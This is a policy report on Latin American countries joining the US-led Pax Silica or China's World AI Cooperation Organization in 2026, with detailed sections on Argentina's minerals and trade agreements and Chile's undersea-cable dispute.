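# Latin America between Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2026

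## What Pax Silica and WAICO are, and who in Latin America signed

Pax Silica is a US-led initiative, launched in December 2025, to secure the supply chains behind artificial intelligence, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Its founding treaty was signed on 16 July 2026 by 29 countries, including China. According to reports in June, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama were joining Pax Silica. Three weeks later, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela signed the WAICO agreement, and Nicaragua reportedly did too. Paraguay joined Pax Silica in October.

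Analysts tend to describe such choices as either alignment or hedging. Alignment means siding with one great power across several fields and accepting some damage to relations with its rival. Hedging means keeping useful ties with rival powers so that a break with either would do limited harm. Whether a signature is evidence of alignment or hedging depends on what the government promised, and governments promise quite different things in the three texts.

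### Why AI needs minerals, power and partners

AI models run on specialised chips, and training a large model takes many thousands of them at once. The chips sit in data centres, which use electricity day and night for computing and cooling. Making the chips requires a long chain of suppliers. Some factories print circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, and others make the fast memory that feeds data to the processors. Copper carries the power, lithium goes into backup batteries, and rare earths, a family of metals, go into the magnets of motors and generators. Governments call such materials critical minerals when industry needs them and somebody could cut off the supply.

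Le Grand Continent's *¿puede Pekín rivalizar con la Pax Silica estadounidense?* (2026), an analysis in a European journal of geopolitics, lists the few countries that control bottlenecks in that chain. The Netherlands has a monopoly on the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips. South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Britain has a key role in the architecture of ARM chips. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have capital and cheap energy for data centres. All five belong to Pax Silica. Taiwan, which makes more than 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, attended the group's June summit but did not sign.

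China's hold on the AI supply chain is strongest in minerals. Benzinga's *US, Allies Move To Strengthen AI Supply Chains* (2026) presented the June summit as an effort to reduce dependence on China for critical minerals and rare earths. Washington wants partners beyond the chipmaking countries mainly because each mine, refinery or port outside China's reach reduces Beijing's leverage. The governments at the summit also discussed selling AI systems abroad together, so Washington wants customers too.

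Beijing has more to gain from recruiting users of its technology than from recruiting suppliers. According to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, China's core AI industries were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about 175 billion US dollars) in 2025, and the country had more than 6,200 AI enterprises. Those firms benefit when other countries adopt compatible technology. For a Latin American government, China's market and technology are presumably much of WAICO's attraction. Le Grand Continent's argument that WAICO has no member in a strategic position in AI can only be true of the members other than China.

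The two governments also disagree about who should write rules for AI. The Trump administration opposes working with international governing bodies on AI frameworks, as Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported, although its officials still discuss some issues with allies. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* judges that China wants to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance. A government could want both the supply-chain partnership that Washington offers and membership of Beijing's organisation.

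### The Pax Silica Declaration

A country joins Pax Silica by signing the Pax Silica Declaration. Seven countries signed at the launch: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, according to its embassy in Washington. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026), a timeline for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington, counts 25 signatories by August 2026.

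Much of the growth came in one week. On 25 June 2026, the State Department held the second Pax Silica summit at the US Institute of Peace in Washington. Jacob Helberg, who designed the initiative and runs economic affairs at the department, announced that nine new parties had signed, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). A day later, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, counted ten new countries that week. A late signature could explain the difference, as could a different way of counting the European Union, whose executive signed on the day of the summit.

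Kertai describes the Declaration as a framework for strengthening critical supply chains and coordinating economic security, covering critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes the EU's own undertaking as working with global partners on AI and supply-chain security. Such a general duty to cooperate leaves governments wide latitude. They make firmer commitments in separate deals, and Kertai notes that participating countries have since developed new agreements, investment initiatives and mechanisms for supply-chain cooperation. What a Latin American member has conceded therefore depends on those deals as well as the Declaration.

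The Declaration works as a political commitment. A government joins by signing, without parliamentary ratification. The EU, for example, appeared among the members on the same day that the Commission signed. Leaving should be about as simple, since a government can announce that it no longer holds to the commitment. It may then lose any investment or trade deals that came with membership, and it would displease the US government.

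Members mostly get access to companies, investors and officials from other member countries. The June summit brought AI companies, investors and senior executives together with officials from at least two dozen countries, who sought partnerships and investment from fellow signatories. The UAE's delegation included technology institutions such as G42 and MGX, and according to the embassy, much of the real work happened in side conversations. The Commission expects new opportunities for European business and better coordination among trusted allies. Members are not guaranteed any amount of investment, but one with something the others need, such as lithium, can more easily turn access into investment.

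The State Department has always presented Pax Silica as concerning AI more than semiconductors, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysis of what India could expect from it. The analysis found that Indian media nonetheless took it for a semiconductor grouping, and that some observers called it a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The scope matters for Latin America because an initiative that covers everything AI needs has an obvious use for a copper exporter or a country with a canal, whereas one limited to chips would have little use for either.

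Pax Silica's stated aim is to reduce global dependence on China, but membership did not prevent Kazakhstan from later signing the agreement for the Chinese-led WAICO.

### The AI Opportunity Statement

The June summit produced a second text, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement. Helberg's office issued it on 25 June, and 35 countries signed. Signing it does not make a country a member of Pax Silica, because admission is a separate step. Bahrain's ambassador signed while his country was still waiting for formal admission, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*.

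The Statement deals with domestic policy more directly than the Declaration does. MLex summarised the central commitment as pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. In the more detailed account by Middle East AI News, signatories agree to

- regulate AI in a way that favours innovation;
- carry out joint research and development on energy infrastructure and critical minerals, and cooperate on trusted semiconductor supply chains;
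- explore exporting AI "technology stacks" together to partner countries, meaning packages that run from chips and connectivity up to software;
- widen access to computing power and new data centres;
- make it easier for venture capital and research partnerships to cross borders.

In US technology policy, "trusted" generally describes suppliers that Washington considers free of Chinese control. A signatory that took the supply chain clause seriously would therefore find it harder to buy Chinese equipment for the same networks, even though the clause concerns cooperation and does not ban such purchases.

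Like the Declaration, the Statement is a political text that takes effect on signature, and a government can drop it just as simply. Its wording is loose, so a country that agrees to "explore" joint exports can meet that commitment by holding some meetings. The regulatory promise could be more constraining. A government that signs and then brings in a strict AI law would be acting against a position it had publicly endorsed, and American companies could quote the Statement in their lobbying. In return, signatories can hope for computing power, data centres and capital, though the amounts depend on private firms. The commitments concern policy and commerce, and none of those in the Middle East AI News summary depends on whether a country belongs to another AI body.

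### The WAICO agreement

China's premier, Li Qiang, first proposed WAICO in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, compares WAICO to the OECD-associated Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, but says WAICO's main constituency is developing countries (*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, 2026).

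Countries signed the agreement establishing WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) and Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) both list 29 signatories. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. President Xi Jinping announced the organisation the next day and described it as a response to the call of the Global South. Guterres called it a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi had launched in 2023, and told the conference that every nation needs a seat at the table.

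According to the ministry's summary of the agreement, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". Its working principle is "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a stock phrase in Chinese diplomacy that does not specify what any member must pay.

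WAICO's functions are more concrete. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a grouping of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists three: harmonising technical standards, making AI systems interoperable and supporting open-source software. The work on standards could matter most, because products built to a shared standard sell more easily in every country that adopts it, and China has by far the largest AI industry among the signatories. Common standards could give a member such as Brazil cheaper technology and, over time, make it more dependent on Chinese suppliers.

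According to SESEC, WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council may grant observer status, which would let a government follow the work without joining. The Chinese ministry's summary leaves out how the Council votes, which matters to small members.

WAICO members can expect technology exchanges, joint research and an effort to reduce inequalities in access to AI, according to *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026), published by Forum Macao, a forum for trade between China and Portuguese-speaking countries. Xi made a more specific offer in his speech, promising 5,000 places in specialised AI training by 2031, Le Grand Continent reports. The places are for developing countries in general, so a Latin American government might benefit without signing anything.

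Unlike the two American texts, the WAICO agreement is a treaty and can be legally binding, but it does not yet bind most signatories. By signing, a country normally signals that it intends to join, and it becomes bound through ratification, the domestic approval that follows. Until then, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which codifies the general rules, requires only that a signatory refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Even that duty ends if the signatory makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A government that signed in July and then lost interest could leave the agreement unratified.

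China ratified first. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, voted for the agreement on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026), so no Latin American signatory had ratified before that date. WAICO was still being set up nearly four months after the ceremony. On 9 November, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, Xinhua, 2026) quoted the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who said that China would press on with turning it into a working organisation.

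It is less clear how many ratifications bring the agreement into force. The decision of 6 November, as printed in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is one sentence long and gives no threshold, and Guo mentioned none. If a treaty has no rule on this, the Vienna Convention requires the consent of every state that negotiated it. Founding treaties with dozens of signatories usually require fewer ratifications, so that one slow parliament can't hold up the others. A treaty's withdrawal clause, if it has one, governs how a country leaves. Without one, a party may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give twelve months' notice. WAICO will therefore probably be harder to leave than Pax Silica once a country ratifies.

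New countries can still sign. After 29 countries signed at the July ceremony, Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. That makes 37, but Guo spoke in November of 38 founding members, so at least one more country seems to have signed since. Beijing also calls the later signatories "founding members", though in the narrower sense the founding signatories are only the countries that signed at the ceremony.

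### The Latin American signatures

In July, the Chinese ministry named only five WAICO signatories besides China: Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. Three press reports also list Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. Zol FM's *China impulsa la gobernanza global de la IA* takes these names from the Russian state agency Sputnik, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* credits Reuters for its account of the signing. The third is MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), published on the day of the June summit, lists Argentina and Costa Rica as members of Pax Silica.

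| Country | Text | Date of signature | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Pax Silica Declaration | By 25 June 2026 | On the list in The National |
| Costa Rica | Pax Silica Declaration | By 25 June 2026 | On the list in The National |
| Chile | Pax Silica Declaration | June 2026 | Reported; missing from that list |
| Panama | Pax Silica Declaration | June 2026 | Reported; missing from that list |
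| El Salvador | Pax Silica Declaration or AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | Reported as a new member; missing from that list |
| Brazil | WAICO agreement | 16 July 2026 | Forum Macao and several press reports |
| Cuba | WAICO agreement | 16 July 2026 | Several press reports |
| Venezuela | WAICO agreement | 16 July 2026 | Several press reports |
| Nicaragua | WAICO agreement | 16 July 2026 | Reported; not among the three names above |
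| Dominica (Caribbean) | WAICO agreement | 30 July 2026 | Fudan University |
| Paraguay | Pax Silica Declaration | October 2026 | Reported; later than Kertai's count of 25 |

Dominica here is the small island state, not the Dominican Republic. The English notice calls its envoy the "Dominican Ambassador", which could refer to either country, but CCTV News' Chinese report, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), uses the Chinese name for Dominica.

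El Salvador's status is harder to establish, partly because the press used "declaration" for both the Declaration and the Statement. The National wrote that 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity, and MLex's headline has a "Pax Silica AI declaration", but both mean the Statement. A report that a government signed "the declaration" that week could therefore refer to either text. The National's list of 21 members omits El Salvador, which would fit a country that had signed only the Statement, as Bahrain had. But the list also omits Chile and Panama, so it may just be incomplete. Kertai's count of 25 in August leaves room for all three countries and one more, so El Salvador could have signed the Declaration, but the count doesn't confirm that it did. Its membership is best treated as reported but unconfirmed, and it shouldn't be used as evidence of the region's alignment.

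Nicaragua presents a similar puzzle. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East breaks the 29 founding signatories down into 10 African and 12 Asian countries plus Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. That adds up to 28. China is certainly one of the 29, since Wang Yi signed for it, so everything depends on whether the twelve Asian countries include China:

- If they do, one place is left over, and Nicaragua can fill it: 10 + 12 + 3 + 4 = 29.
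- If they do not, China itself is the missing country, and there is no room for Nicaragua: 10 + 12 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 29.

The publicly named Asian signatories are not enough to decide between the two. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Laos, Pakistan, Indonesia and Oman make eight, and China would be a ninth, which still leaves three or four Asian countries unnamed. Three Latin American founding signatories are well attested, and a fourth is therefore possible.

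## Argentina joins Pax Silica

Argentina joined Pax Silica in the last week of June 2026, after President Javier Milei's government had spent two years moving closer to Washington. The two countries signed a first memorandum on critical minerals in 2024, according to Panorama Minero's *U.S. Deploys Financing Tools for Argentina's Critical Minerals*. In September 2025 the US Treasury agreed a currency swap line with Argentina's central bank, and in November the two governments settled the outline of a trade deal that gave priority to critical minerals (Blakemore, Harmon and Albe, *From alignment to action*, Atlantic Council, 2026). The commitments that bear most on China came in February 2026.

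### The February agreements

On 4 February, Secretary of State Marco Rubio convened a meeting on critical minerals in Washington. Delegations from 54 countries and the European Commission attended, and the United States signed 11 bilateral frameworks and memoranda of understanding on minerals, according to S&P Global's *US signs 11 critical mineral frameworks, MOUs to strengthen supply chain* (2026). Vice President JD Vance proposed a trading bloc with minimum prices for critical minerals, which would protect new mines from cheaper competitors, mainly Chinese ones.

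Argentina's text was a "framework instrument" on the mining and processing of critical minerals. It provided for public and private finance, simpler permits, and cooperation on geological mapping and recycling, Miller and Sigal reported for Reuters in *Argentina y EEUU firman acuerdo sobre minerales críticos*. The foreign ministry called it an opportunity for growth. Mining exports had risen 30 per cent in 2025, to 6.04 billion dollars, and the ministry forecast that they could pass 20 billion within seven years.

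The next day Foreign Minister Pablo Quirno and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, signed a much broader text, as USTR's *Ambassador Greer Signs the United States–Argentina Agreement on Reciprocal Trade and Investment* (2026) announced. Under the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade and Investment (2026), Argentina undertakes to

- treat US investors in critical minerals and energy at least as well as its own;
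- give the United States priority as a partner for copper, lithium and other critical minerals;
- cooperate with US export controls, and work to ensure that Argentine companies do not undermine them;
- explore a mechanism for reviewing foreign investments that might threaten national security;
- buy no nuclear reactors, fuel rods or enriched uranium from "certain countries", which the clause does not name.

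The United States promises less on investment. Its Export-Import Bank (EXIM) and its development finance agency, the DFC, will "consider supporting" projects in critical sectors. The agreement needs Argentina's domestic approval before it can take effect. In September the US chargé d'affaires in Buenos Aires said she hoped Argentina would ratify it, Panorama Minero reported. Once the agreement is in force, either side can leave with six months' notice.

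At a press conference on 6 February, Quirno said of the minerals deal, "This, as of today, does not imply that China cannot participate" (Miller and O'Boyle, *Argentina trade deals with US do not box out China, minister says*). The words "as of today" allowed for a later change of policy. He added that China already had investments in Argentine minerals. On the same day, he attributed the trade agreement to a political choice "to align ourselves with the top world power" (Buenos Aires Herald, *Argentina-US deal*). The two remarks are compatible if the government wanted to side with Washington politically while leaving companies free to accept Chinese investment.

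### The June signature

Quirno announced on 24 June that Argentina would join Pax Silica that week. According to Roca (2026), in *Qué es la Pax Silica, el acuerdo para blindar la IA*, Argentina's ambassador in Washington, the technology entrepreneur Alec Oxenford, signed at the State Department's invitation. He probably signed on 25 June, the first day of the summit. Deputy Maximiliano Ferraro gives that date in a request for information he filed in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house of Congress. A second request (2026), from deputy María Teresa García, gives 24 June, but Quirno's post that day still used the future tense.

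It is harder to establish what Oxenford signed, but it was most likely both the AI Opportunity Statement and the Pax Silica Declaration. Ferraro and Inversor Latam's *Argentina se suma a Pax Silica* (2026) both name the Statement as the text that brought Argentina in, although signing it does not make a country a member. *Argentina joins the Pax Silica alliance* (Pollio, 2026) lists 35 signatories of "the declaration", but these must be the Statement's signatories, because they include Bahrain, which was still waiting for admission. There is better evidence that Argentina also signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Jewish Insider reported that Helberg, the initiative's designer, told the summit that Argentina would join that week. A proposed lower-house declaration welcoming the move (Giudici, Arabia and colleagues, 2026) treats the two texts separately and counts Argentina among 23 signatories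 of the Pax Silica Declaration.

Quirno wanted Argentina to become a "reliable supplier" of critical minerals and strategic resources for AI, which Inversor Latam identified as minerals and energy. Argentina already exports lithium, and shale production at Vaca Muerta in Patagonia has made energy one of its fastest-growing exports. The country has mined no copper since 2018, so any copper for Pax Silica partners will have to come from new or reopened mines. In return, Pollio reported, Quirno expected Argentina to share in the members' joint efforts to attract investment, build infrastructure and offer incentives along the AI supply chain, but he gave no amounts.

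None of the known terms of either June text excludes Chinese investment, so Quirno's February assurance still held after the signing, and the government does not appear to have withdrawn it by early December. The trade agreement is more likely to change the position. If Argentina ratifies it and then sets up an investment review, the government will be able to legally block a Chinese purchase of a mine, though using that power would still be a political decision.

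### Objections in Congress

Ferraro's request deals mainly with the government's authority to sign. He asked for full copies of everything Oxenford had signed, and asked whether any of it was binding and whether it amounted to a treaty that Congress must approve. He also asked whether the government had consulted the provinces, which, under Argentina's constitution, own the minerals. Both June texts are political commitments, so the government has a reasonable case that neither needs a vote. But this also means Argentina cannot enforce any benefit it expects from them.

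García objected to the economic model, arguing that the June texts and the February framework give Argentina a place only as a supplier of raw materials, with no technology transfer or gain in productive capacity. She compared this to the old economy built on farm exports. She also criticised a commitment in the framework to tell Washington as early as possible about future tenders and projects of interest. Federico Vaccarezza, an economist at the National University of La Plata, was more hopeful. He told Pollio that the rivalry between China and the United States had given Argentina a rare chance to enter technology supply chains. But he too asked whether the country would supply only natural resources or also develop its knowledge industries, which exported about $10 billion of services in the year to March 2026.

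The fullest reply has come from Giudici and 14 other deputies who support the government. They want Argentina to refine lithium to battery grade, then make cells, and finally assemble storage systems for data centres and electric vehicles. They argue that membership "could" improve access to DFC loans and guarantees that would help to pay for this. The February framework covers processing as well as mining, but it is not known to commit anyone to building a plant. *Minerales críticos* (2026), a study by the foreign ministry (Cancillería), gives some reason for García's doubts. According to the study, most mineral-rich countries have a smaller share of refining than of mining, because refining needs complex engineering and tends to develop alongside manufacturing.

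Perfil's *Pax Sílica* (2026) reported growing doubts about the future of an Argentine nuclear reactor project and demands in Congress for an explanation. Milei's nuclear plan includes a 300-megawatt reactor of Argentine design, partly to supply power for AI. The ban in the February trade agreement covers purchases from certain foreign countries, so it would affect an Argentine design only if the reactor needed fuel from one of them.

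The foreign ministry does not appear to have publicly answered either request. Both are draft resolutions, which the ministry has little obligation to answer unless the chamber adopts them.

### Argentina's ties with China

Argentina's largest trading partners in 2025 were Brazil, China, the European Union and the United States, in that order. The ranking comes from *The United States, Argentina, and Seizing the Moment for American AI*, a CSIS commentary, co-written by a Microsoft director, that urges Washington to export American AI to Argentina.

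Blakemore and colleagues put total Chinese investment in Argentina at more than 23 billion dollars. About 8 billion went to buying energy and mining assets, and another 10.6 billion financed infrastructure, including hydroelectric dams and the Belgrano Cargas freight railway, which links the mining north-west to export routes. In lithium, CARI, a foreign policy institute in Buenos Aires, counts 12 assets with Chinese capital, with cumulative investment of over 3.4 billion dollars. China's Ganfeng built a lithium plant in Salta province for 800 million dollars, and the plant is already exporting. Canadian and Australian companies lead the main advanced copper projects, so a turn away from China would disrupt lithium far more than copper.

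The central bank also depends on Beijing for some of its reserves. Argentina and China maintain an 18 billion dollar currency swap, which lets each central bank draw on the other's currency. Argentina can use the yuan to support the peso or pay for imports. It renewed a 5 billion dollar portion in April 2025, well into Milei's term. The American swap line agreed that September gave Argentina another source of support, but in April 2026 Blakemore and colleagues described the Chinese swap as still in place.

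The United States would find it hard to replace Chinese investment through agreements with the national government alone. Argentina's Andean mines are often more than 1,000 kilometres from an Atlantic port, and Milei has frozen most public infrastructure spending. Chinese firms offer provinces a single package of finance, engineering and construction, sometimes including roads or municipal services. The provinces own the minerals and issue the key permits, so a governor who needs a road has good reason to keep talking to Chinese companies, regardless of what Oxenford signed in Washington.

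Even a mine with American financing might sell to China. Many copper mines produce concentrate, which smelters turn into metal, and China has about half of the world's smelting capacity. Panorama Minero points out that mining companies choose a destination based on price, contracts and available capacity. Unless Pax Silica members build smelters elsewhere, some of the new Argentine copper will probably go to China.

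### Investment incentives and data centres

Argentina's main offer to investors is the Incentive Regime for Large Investments (RIGI in Spanish), which Congress passed in 2024. A project worth more than 200 million dollars gets 30 years of stable tax, customs and regulatory rules. Its corporate income tax falls from 35 to 25 per cent, and it pays no export duties after three years. The regime also loosens currency controls for the project in stages. Argentina defaulted in 2001, 2014 and 2020 and has repeatedly changed its policies, so the long guarantee may matter more to investors than the lower tax. Critics argue that the guarantee limits what later governments can do to develop industry.

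Daniel González, an energy and mining official, said in April 2026 that the government had approved 36 RIGI projects and was close to approving ten more, according to El Cronista. Approval gives a company the benefits of the regime but does not show how much it has spent. Shortly before the Pax Silica signature, the lower house approved a regime for new industries, which the press calls "Super RIGI". The trade agreement would speed up the consideration of eligible American mining projects under RIGI. The original regime predates Pax Silica by more than a year and does not require membership in it.

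The data centre plans are much larger than anything investors have yet built. Patagonia offers a cool climate, wind power, shale gas and empty land (Cyprus Mail, *Tech explores Argentina's Patagonia for mega data centers*, 2026). OpenAI's proposed Stargate data centre there would cost 25 billion dollars and draw 500 megawatts (Cawley, *OpenAI targets Argentina's freezing Patagonia*, 2026). Two other developers, Green Capital and FlexDomes, plan wind-powered sites of 120 to 3,000 megawatts. In September, Reuters' *Frio e terras baratas* (2026) described the Argentine projects as at an early stage. The OpenAI plan can't be a result of membership either, since the company and its partner, Sur Energy, announced it as a letter of intent in October 2025, two months before Pax Silica began.

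| Investment | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI data centre | $25 billion, 500 MW | Planned |
| Green Capital and FlexDomes data centres | 120 to 3,000 MW | Planned |
| Vicuña, Glencore and other mining projects | Almost $30 billion | Proposed, according to CARI |
| Chinese capital in 12 lithium assets | Over $3.4 billion | Invested |
| Ganfeng lithium plant, probably part of the line above | $800 million | Built and exporting |

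### Results by December 2026

Pax Silica membership does not appear to have led to any project in Argentina by early December 2026. Helberg announced several ventures at the June summit, including a $50 million commitment to a platform for moving AI-related goods and an economic security zone in Kazakhstan, but Jewish Insider mentioned none in Argentina. Ferraro asked whether the country would have access to the $250 million Washington had pledged to an investment consortium for energy and minerals.

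American agencies promoted their finance at a forum on critical minerals in Buenos Aires in September. The DFC assesses a mine on how advanced the project is, its permits, the developer's abilities, the capital already committed, and environmental and social standards. The US Trade and Development Agency pays for feasibility studies and pilot projects at an earlier stage. Its country manager for Latin America, Brenda Quiroz Maday, told the forum that her "scoreboard" stood at six for Brazil and one for Argentina, and invited the audience to change it. Brazil does not belong to Pax Silica, so a supply of well-prepared projects seems to matter more than membership for this kind of finance.

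## Chile joins Pax Silica with China as its largest customer

Chile signed the Pax Silica Declaration on about 26 June 2026, within a day or two of Argentina. Its decision is harder to explain than Argentina's, because Chile sends a larger share of its exports to China than any other Latin American country. For decades Chile stayed on good terms with both China, its top trading partner, and the United States, its leading foreign investor. Bloomberg's *Trump Takes Anti-China Crusade to Chile Ahead of Latin America Summit* (2026) said in February that this period seemed to be over, after Washington punished three Chilean officials over a Chinese cable.

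### The undersea cable

China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, wants to lay a fibre-optic cable called the Chile-China Express from Hong Kong to the Valparaíso region. In the Pardee School of Global Studies' *Heine Discusses U.S. Visa Sanctions Over Chile–China Undersea Cable Proposal*, Jorge Heine, a former Chilean ambassador to China, said that all of Chile's internet traffic to Asia must first pass through the United States and that American companies have a de facto monopoly on the country's international fibre connections. A direct cable would give Chile a second route to Asia, but a Chinese state company would run it.

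On 27 January, the telecoms ministry under President Gabriel Boric signed a decree allowing China Mobile to install and operate the cable. It annulled the decree 48 hours later, citing technical errors, according to MercoPress (2026). That same day, China's environment ministry authorised work on one section, as Convergencia Latina's *China authorizes submarine cable works to Chile on Jan 29* (2026) reported. Boric's government maintained that it was still evaluating the project and had never formally approved it, because the Comptroller General, who reviews the legality of decrees, had not cleared this one.

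On 20 February, Washington revoked the visas of Chile's telecoms minister, Juan Carlos Muñoz, his undersecretary, Claudio Araya, and Araya's chief of staff, Guillermo Petersen. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of undermining regional security, and the entry ban also covered their immediate families, Bloomberg's Mufarech and Gonzalez reported in *US Revokes Visas For Chile Officials Over China Cable Plan*. Chile's foreign minister at the time, Alberto van Klaveren, called the accusation "absolutely false" and sent a protest note.

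The US ambassador, Brandon Judd, replied that he had warned the Chilean authorities, and he referred to intrusions into Chilean telecoms systems by "foreign malicious actors". He does seem to have warned them. Boric called the visa decision a surprise, but Araya and Petersen later told the New York Times that the government had known of the threat since January, according to Ex-Ante's *Cable chino* (2026). The threat may therefore have been the real reason for annulling the decree, though the ministry never said so.

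The Rio Times' *Chile Joins US Minerals Push With New Signed Agreements* instead attributes the sanctions to a lithium tender that Chile awarded to a Chinese state company and cancelled two days later. That attribution looks like a mistake, because the article names the company as "Mobile China" and the two-day interval matches the cable decree.

The dispute has not fully ended. Boric and his successor, José Antonio Kast, clashed over the cable in March, which disrupted the handover between them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China in Latin America* (2026). Kast's government then neither approved nor rejected the cable. In July the telecoms regulator asked the Chinese company for more information, according to El Mostrador's *Cable China Express sigue en evaluación a cinco meses de crisis* (2026). In August Washington restored Muñoz's visa, Cooperativa's *EE.UU. restituyó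 visa al exministro Juan Carlos Muñoz* (2026) reported.

In late September the government was still reviewing the Chinese undersea cable (Vargas, *Chinese Undersea Cable to Chile Still Under Review Despite US Objections*, 2026), although Judd had already declared the project over. Louis de Grange, the minister responsible, said that it "sigue su curso natural" (is taking its natural course) (24 Horas, *Ministro de Grange afirma que proyecto de cable chino*, 2026). The cable was not among Kast's priorities when he toured Asia in November (BioBioChile, *El cable submarino chino queda fuera de las prioridades de la gira*, 2026). Gilberto Aranda, an academic at the University of Chile, expected the government to leave the project on hold to avoid upsetting Washington, though he thought China was still interested (El Mostrador, *Gilberto Aranda*, 2026).

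Delay suits Kast, since it gives Washington most of what it wants without openly refusing Beijing. It may also make the Chinese cable less necessary, because Google and a Chilean state company, Desarrollo País, are building another Pacific cable, Humboldt (Ex-Ante's *Cómo avanza el cable submarino de Google con el Estado* (2026)). Humboldt will run to Australia and should open in 2027 (Ortiz-Freuler's *Chile turned to China for an undersea cable. The U.S. said no* (2026)).

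*Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain* (Ng, 2025) reports that the declaration's signatories seek to build "trusted" information networks, including fibre-optic cables and data centres. The text is non-binding, so Chile could still approve China Mobile's cable, but doing so would be hard to reconcile with the declaration it signed in June.

### From the March statement to the June signature

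Kast, a conservative, took office on 11 March. A day later, his government and the United States signed a joint statement on critical minerals and rare earths. The US deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau, told journalists in Chile, "We will discuss how we can work together" (Cambero, 2026, *Chile and US eye collaboration on critical minerals and rare earths*).

Landau's description was accurate, because the statement mainly commits the two governments to talks. The law firm DLA Piper's *US and Chile sign joint declaration on critical minerals* (2026) lists the topics as

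- ways of strengthening supply chains;
- joint projects that could fill gaps in them;
- the management of mineral scrap;
- possible sources of finance.

The first meeting was due within 15 days, and the two sides hoped to reach a more detailed agreement later. Argentina had gone further in February by promising to give the United States priority as a partner for its minerals, a commitment Chile did not make in March.

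American finance could affect where Chilean minerals go. DLA Piper notes that the Trump administration has told its lenders, the DFC and EXIM, to fund mining projects whose output goes to the United States. A Chilean mine that took one of these loans might have less to sell to China.

On 20 April the two governments signed two more agreements in Santiago, on mining and security. The Rio Times called them "binding instruments", but Chile had not released the full texts at the time, so the description was hard to check. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, signed for the United States. His involvement suggests Washington sees Chilean minerals partly as a matter of national security.

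Chile's ambassador in Washington signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 26 June, and Chile also joined the AI Opportunity Statement, according to *Conscious Dependence* (Amigo, 2026), a paper for the Chilean security think tank AthenaLab. That date would explain why The National's list of 25 June left Chile out, and perhaps why press counts of the new signatories differed by one. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates all ten new signatures to 25 June, so the exact day is slightly uncertain.

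AthenaLab had recommended closer involvement in May, when Chile supplied minerals for AI but had no say over access to the most advanced models. Amigo welcomed the accession but pointed out that it guaranteed little. On 12 June the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with no exception for allies. Chile signed during the suspension, which lasted until 1 July.

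Amigo wants Chile to ask for advance notice of future suspensions and to negotiate its own guaranteed access with Washington. Although he supports Pax Silica, he also wants Chile to assess open Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 without excluding them automatically.

### What Chile sells to China

Chile is the world's largest copper producer, with 23 per cent of output, and the second-largest lithium producer, with more than 20 per cent. It also has nearly 30 per cent of the world's lithium reserves, according to DLA Piper. These shares probably make it the most valuable mineral supplier among the Latin American members.

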